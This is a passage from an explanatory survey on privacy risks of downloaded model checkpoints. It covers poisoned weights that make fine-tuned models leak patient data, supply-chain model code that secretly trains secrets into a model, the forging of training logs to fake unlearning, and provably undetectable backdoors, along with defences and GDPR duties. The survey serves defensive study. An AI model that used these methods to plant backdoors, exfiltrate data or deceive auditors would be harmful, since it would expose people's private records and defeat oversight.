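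However, at a loose epsilon such as 8, the attacker could identify only a few members with high confidence, and most would remain unidentified. The value of 5.8 comes from a very strict cut-off, at which the attack would flag only about 4 in 100,000 members and 1 in 10 million non-members. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would find 14% of members, more than four times the 3.2% in Rashid and colleagues' test at an epsilon of 10, though the models and data were very different.

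The experiments also used image classifiers with most layers frozen, which makes it easier to keep the special unit intact. Nobody appears to have built an equally strong attack on differentially private fine-tuning of a language model. Still, Feng and Tramèr's result means that any proof of a smaller epsilon for attackers who see only the final model must include assumptions that rule out such starting weights.

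### Deletion requests that depend on the model's outputs

Many unlearning definitions assume that people's deletion requests don't depend on how the model behaves. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives two examples of why this matters. Alice sees nothing worrying when a model is released, but asks for her personal data to be removed when the model starts repeating it several updates later. Bob's data is in a model whose developer handles all deletion requests together and then publishes the weights. He makes no request because the early version doesn't reveal his data, but the published version does, when it is too late for a request to help.

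Alice's request is adaptive, meaning that it depends on earlier outputs. With such requests, even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) shows this with a service that publishes the sum of its records, which are either −2, −1 and 2 (sum −1) or −2, 1 and 2 (sum 1). If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive record does. The service then publishes the sum of the remaining records, which is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who knows how people react, but sees only the new sum, can tell whether the deleted middle record was −1 or 1.

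Something similar could happen with a clinic's model. If the model reveals that someone is a patient, others from the same community may ask the clinic to delete their records. The model is then retrained on unusually few records from that community, which hints at the first person's identity even after the clinic has deleted that person's record too. Chourasia and Shah also constructed an algorithm that exactly satisfies an existing definition of adaptive unlearning, yet lets an attacker who designs the requests identify a record deleted at the tenth update with at least 99.2% probability.

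They propose a stricter definition. The model after a deletion must be nearly indistinguishable from one produced without the deleted record or any requests it influenced, and the service may not keep hidden data that could carry the record into later models. They prove that this is impossible under adaptive requests unless the service also protects the privacy of the records it keeps. Differential privacy for those records plus an ordinary deletion guarantee is enough, but the bound weakens with each earlier output that the requests depend on. A poisoned checkpoint that exposes retained records can therefore also undermine the protection of deleted ones.

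Cohen and colleagues reply that this definition is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because it rules out a public bulletin board where people can post messages and later remove them, since a message might influence who else asks for a deletion. It is too weak because it judges each release separately. A service could publish a random bit string, then after a deletion publish the same string with the bits flipped wherever the deleted record has a 1. Anyone who compared the two strings could recover the record, even though each string is random on its own. Chourasia and Shah deliberately leave out such comparisons, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request.

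Cohen and colleagues instead focus on people whose records remain. Under their definition, an attacker who has seen the first model and knows the deleted records must learn nothing more about the retained records from later updates. This would rule out the reverse order, in which a user's deletion triggers a planted leak, but not Rashid and colleagues' attack. In that attack, the first fine-tuned model already contains the leak, and the definition does not restrict what the first release reveals.

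### Why an auditor must check the procedure

A user may also claim to have unlearned records without doing so. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that nobody can verify such a claim by inspecting the final weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

A training log can be faked, although it seems to offer better evidence. It lists the batches, settings and intermediate checkpoints, so an auditor can repeat each step and check that the result matches. The auditor has to allow small errors because different hardware gives slightly different results. Thudi and colleagues show how a dishonest hospital could exploit this allowance, using a method they call forging. Wherever Ms Olsen's letter appears in a batch, the hospital finds a batch of other letters with almost the same gradient and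 logs that instead. Every step passes the check and her letter doesn't appear in the log, but the model hasn't changed.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a model's owner can prove only that they ran a particular procedure, and only under outside scrutiny that can detect forging. Certified unlearning has the same problem, since somebody still has to confirm that the owner ran the certified algorithm.

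Later work disagrees about how easy forging is. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves under certain assumptions that data points with almost the same gradient as a given record are extremely rare. The forger would have to use unusual data, which an auditor could in principle detect. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) presents two ways for a model's owner to pass verification while keeping the influence of the deleted data. The difficulty of forging depends largely on how much error the auditor accepts, because a looser tolerance gives the forger more batches to choose from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging methods.

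All of this concerns what the user did after downloading the checkpoint. The logs that Thudi and colleagues analyse begin from fixed starting weights, which for a fine-tuned model are the publisher's. A flawless audit could confirm that the hospital retrained from those weights without Ms Olsen's letter, but it would provide no evidence about how the publisher produced them.

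## What a user can check and limit before trusting a checkpoint

A hospital that downloads a checkpoint can verify who published it, check whether anyone has changed the files since, and scan them for hidden code. These checks don't show that the weights are harmless, so the hospital also needs to measure leakage and limit what an attacker could get from the finished model.

### Hashes and signatures

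A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A user who gets the correct hash from a model's original maker can therefore recognise an altered copy. Wen and colleagues recommend that model makers publish these hashes, because an attacker could easily upload a poisoned copy of a popular model under a similar name.

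A digital signature also establishes who released the files. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which one signature covers the hashes of all the files in a release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). If anyone replaces one of these files, verification fails.

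Publishers can sign models with their own keys or through a service called Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a certificate tied to a developer's or company's login, valid just long enough to sign one model. The service also logs each signature, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

Model signing is fairly new. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of the signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle hub is adopting it too.

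A malicious publisher can validly sign a poisoned checkpoint, so signatures are most useful when the user already has reason to trust the signer. If an unknown intermediary signs a compressed copy of a famous model, the signature shows who released the copy but not whether they changed anything besides its size. A user who needs a smaller model can avoid this problem by downloading the original maker's signed weights and compressing them locally.

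### Safe file formats and malware scanners

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when someone loads the file. The newer safetensors format stores the weights as plain data, which removes that risk.

Hubs also scan for malicious files. Hugging Face checks every file in a repository each time its owner uploads a change (*Malware Scanning*). It also uses a tool from the security company JFrog, which examines code inside model files and tries to distinguish harmful code from harmless (*Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service that works with Hugging Face, was adding support for several tools that detect unsafe file loading.

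These scanners find real threats. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog flagged around 100 models on Hugging Face. About half could hijack objects on a user's device, and about a fifth opened a connection that could let an attacker control the device remotely. Security researchers may have uploaded some of the models as tests.

A poisoned checkpoint can be a valid safetensors file with no code in it, so these scanners won't detect it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a privacy-leaking checkpoint in use, and the known examples all come from researchers. This is weak evidence that no others exist, because the hubs' scanners don't test for such leaks and victims may never notice one. The attacker only has to send queries to a public service, and many of these can look like ordinary requests.

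The attack also spans two standard categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, and membership inference and data extraction under privacy attacks. An organisation that assigns them to separate teams could overlook a poisoned download that causes a privacy leak months later.

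### Code that comes with the weights

Safe weight files don't protect a user who also runs code supplied with the model. New model designs often need such code because standard software doesn't support them yet. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required it.

The attack in that paper doesn't need poisoned weights. The supplied code finds secrets in the user's training data and trains the model to return each one in response to a particular query. It leaves this extra training out of the loss the user sees. Training offline doesn't help, because the secrets get out later through the finished model's replies.

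When the user trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using LoRA, the attacker recovered at least 98% of the planted secrets on each of three tasks. Four code scanners raised no alerts, and two AI models failed to identify the theft in a total of 30 code reviews. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 4 stopped the attack, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks that required the model to learn a new ability. The paper warns that malicious code could switch differential privacy off.

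The most direct defence is to refuse to run code from the model's repository and choose a model that standard software supports. A user who must run the repository's code should have an expert trace what it does with the training data, then use only the exact version the expert reviewed, because the publisher could add the attack in a later update.

### Why ordinary tests can't clear the weights

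A user normally tests a downloaded model's accuracy, but these attacks preserve or improve it. The table shows how the poisoned checkpoints from Wen and colleagues performed before fine-tuning, when a user would decide whether to adopt them. The language-model results come from the first version of their paper.

| Model and test | Clean checkpoint | Poisoned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet | 63.4% | 61.5% |
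| CLIP, accuracy on CIFAR-100 | 64.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-Neo poisoned with Ai4Privacy records, loss on Wikipedia text | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| ClinicalBERT, loss in the medical test | 5.01 | 1.42 |

The poisoned ClinicalBERT had a much lower loss than the clean one, so a hospital comparing the two would have preferred it.

More thorough testing can't solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application.

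The first method in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether an input contains a valid digital signature and changes the model's answer if it does. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent. The proof that it is undetectable doesn't cover testers who can inspect the weights, and they might notice the extra component.

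The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses numbers that are supposed to be random. A tester could tell them apart from truly random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. One version of the proof relies on the hardness of lattice problems, and the other on that of sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data. However, the method applies only to two simple kinds of model: those that use random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer.

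These proofs concern classifiers that change their answers when an input contains a trigger, not checkpoints that leak fine-tuning data. They rule out a general test that could declare any model free of backdoors, but a test for one kind of harm may still work. A trigger can be so rare that no tester finds it, but a leak that affects a large share of a user's records should be measurable by fine-tuning the model on similar records.

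*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor can't be hidden in this way if its trigger rule enters the model only through the labels on its training examples. The training process must have learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the process and learn it too. This gives little protection against a malicious publisher, because the result doesn't cover backdoors that the publisher adds by editing the weights directly. The user also wouldn't normally have any examples of the trigger.

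### Testing a checkpoint for leakage

A user can test for leakage before any private data is at risk. The idea is to fine-tune the candidate checkpoint and a trusted reference on the same invented records, then attack both:

1. Write at least 1,000 invented records in the same format as the real ones. Each should contain something nobody could guess, such as a random access code. Pick half of them at random for training and keep the rest as non-members.
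2. Mix the training half into harmless text. Fine-tune both checkpoints on it, using the method, learning rate and number of passes planned for the real data.
3. Run the same membership attacks on both models. Include one that measures how far each record's loss has moved, since that rule was the strongest in several published tests.
4. Give each model the openings of the training records and count how many codes it completes correctly. Also check how highly it ranks each true code among random decoys.
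5. Repeat everything with new random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose the attack finds 10% of members on the reference and 25% on the candidate, at a 1% false-positive rate. With 500 members, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. With only 50 members, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, and the result would be much less certain.

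The reference should have the same design and size as the candidate, because both can affect leakage. If the candidate is presented as a copy of a well-known model, the original is the natural reference, but the user could simply use the original. The test is more useful when the candidate has something the original lacks, such as training on medical text. Higher leakage wouldn't prove the publisher was malicious, since PreCurious works through the same kind of training an honest publisher might do. The hospital should still choose a different checkpoint or add protection, because its patients would be exposed either way.

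This test can miss an attack aimed at particular records. A publisher may have poisoned the checkpoint using real patient letters, while the user tests it with invented ones. In the Ai4Privacy experiment by Wen and colleagues, records that the publisher hadn't targeted still leaked far more than on a clean checkpoint, so a test with similar invented records would probably have revealed the poisoning. But Feng and Tramèr showed that a publisher can build a unit that only one chosen record activates. An invented record would leave that unit unchanged, so the test would find nothing. The test could also miss a recitation backdoor that needs a secret instruction.

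A second test with real records can cover part of this gap. Before launch, the hospital can hold back a random set of real letters, fine-tune both checkpoints on the others and compare the results on a secure computer. An attack on a few people may still not show up in the average. If the publisher targeted five of 500 members and the attack identified all five, the overall true-positive rate would rise by at most one percentage point, which is within sampling error. The hospital should also look for individual letters whose loss fell much further on the candidate than on the reference. Some of these will be false alarms, because losses also vary between training runs.

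The published attack experiments make similar comparisons, but the researchers already knew which checkpoint they had poisoned. Nobody appears to have measured how often such a test catches a poisoned checkpoint when the tester doesn't know whether it is poisoned, or how often it wrongly flags a clean one.

### Limits on training and access

The user controls how the model is trained and what outsiders can get from it. The table summarises how four common limits affect the attacks in the earlier sections and the tampered-code attack.

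| Attack | LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Hiding loss and probability values | Keeping the weights private | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded unlearning | Much weaker in most tests | Blocks the published membership tests, but not extraction | No effect | Much weaker |
| Shifted loss | Weaker | Blocks the published tests | No effect | Limits membership inference |
| PreCurious | Often still strong | Blocks the published membership tests, but not extraction | No effect | Much weaker for membership inference |
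| Data traps | Should disable traps in frozen weights | No effect if the weights are public | Prevents direct reading | Limits what a trap can reveal |
| Recited queries | Almost no effect | No effect | No effect | Stopped it in tests |
| Tampered code | Almost no effect | No effect | No effect | Stopped it, unless the code disables it |

A service that only drafts letters should hide all loss and probability values, and it loses little by doing so because its users need only the text. Wen and colleagues found that showing probabilities for just the five most likely tokens still left a substantial leak. They also note that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the full list if the service lets customers raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens. The attacker can work out a token's original probability by repeatedly adjusting the token until it enters the top five.

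This limit works only if the weights stay private too, since anyone who has them can compute the losses directly. Keeping the weights private also makes data traps much harder to read.

Limiting the number of queries could also help, since Zhang and colleagues' attack used 100,000 or more replies to get its best results. A limit of a few thousand queries per customer would slow the attack, but an attacker could open several accounts, and a smaller sample would still expose some records.

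LoRA is a sensible default when its results are good enough, but the table shows it doesn't protect against every attack. Differential privacy covers the widest range of attacks on the weights and is the only one of these limits with a proven bound, provided the user chooses a small epsilon and runs trusted code.

Combining several limits is safer than relying on one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found experimentally that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. The study covered backdoors and safety training as well as privacy, so it doesn't predict how well any particular combination would stop leaks.

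### TriShield and the claim of zero utility loss

Wei (2026), in *TriShield*, proposes a defence against NeuroImprint, the attack in which a malicious federated-learning server puts data traps in an adapter and sends it to participants. The defence has three steps, all on the participant's side:

1. Before training, it scans the adapter for sets of weights that are nearly constant or nearly identical to one another, and resets them.
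2. It computes a few practice updates on public text without changing the model. The Adam optimizer remembers these gradients and mixes them into later updates, which makes the private text harder to reconstruct.
3. After training, it keeps only the part of the update that points in directions also produced by public text. It discards the rest before the participant sends anything to the server.

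Wei reports that in small tests on GPT-2, the server recovered none of the private text when all three steps were active, whether it used the standard attack or any of five variants designed to get around the defence. Two of the variants passed the scan. One of them recovered nothing even without the defence, and only the third step stopped the other, which recovered four of eight records when that step kept more of the update. The defence therefore depends heavily on how much of the update it discards.

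Wei also claims that TriShield causes zero utility loss, meaning the model remains just as good at its task. The proof assumes that everything useful in the update lies in the directions the third step keeps. In the GPT-2 experiment, this step used 32 public texts to estimate those directions, selected about three directions, and kept about 12% of the gradient. The proof can't show that the other 88% contained nothing useful.

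Wei's experiment is too small to show whether the defence reduces accuracy. Wei measured accuracy on 15 examples from the training data, and the model got eight right without the defence (53.3%) and seven with it (46.7%). A difference of one example is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of 30 percentage points. The larger-scale results, such as a fall from 92.1% to 91.8% on film reviews, are projections. Measuring such a small drop reliably would require testing each model on roughly 65,000 separate examples.

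TriShield also addresses a different situation from downloading a checkpoint. Its scan looks for traps in an adapter supplied by the server, while a user who applies LoRA to a downloaded checkpoint normally creates a new adapter. The scan wouldn't detect changes to the checkpoint's own weights. TriShield's third step might still reduce what fine-tuning records about individuals, but Wei didn't test it against poisoned checkpoints.

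### Deletion requests and legal duties

When a hospital deletes records and deploys a new model, it should take the old one offline, because an attacker who can compare the two may recover text that the new model alone would not reveal. The hospital should also delete unnecessary backups and any saved token probabilities, and restrict access to any copy it must keep for an audit.

The hospital should then measure how much the new model leaks about the retained records, because deleting some records can make some of the others easier to identify. This test requires real records never used for training, so the hospital should set some aside from the beginning. It should run the same attack on the old and new models, report the false-positive rate for each, and check individual records as well as the average.

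European law puts these responsibilities on the hospital even if somebody else made the base model. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased in certain situations, such as when they withdraw the consent on which its use depended. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data must then erase it without undue delay. A hospital doesn't have to grant every request, because the law makes exceptions, including some for public health and legal claims. Article 17 doesn't mention machine-learning models or prescribe a method of unlearning.

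In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It says that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain that data from it, either by extracting it directly or through queries. Regulators must judge this case by case, and the opinion lists tests of resistance to membership inference and data extraction among the relevant evidence. A hospital that has run the leakage tests could therefore give a regulator the results as evidence, but if they show that the model exposes patient letters, the hospital can hardly argue that the model is anonymous.

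Under the opinion, organisations that deploy other people's models should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer used personal data unlawfully. This assessment covers the data used to develop the original model, so a checkpoint could pass it and still be poisoned to leak private data. The duty to guard against sabotage comes more directly from Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security measures appropriate to the risk.

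If the hospital discovers that its checkpoint is poisoned, it should take the service offline and fine-tune again from a different checkpoint. Deleting individual records and retraining from the same checkpoint won't fix the problem. If someone has already extracted patient data, the hospital must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.
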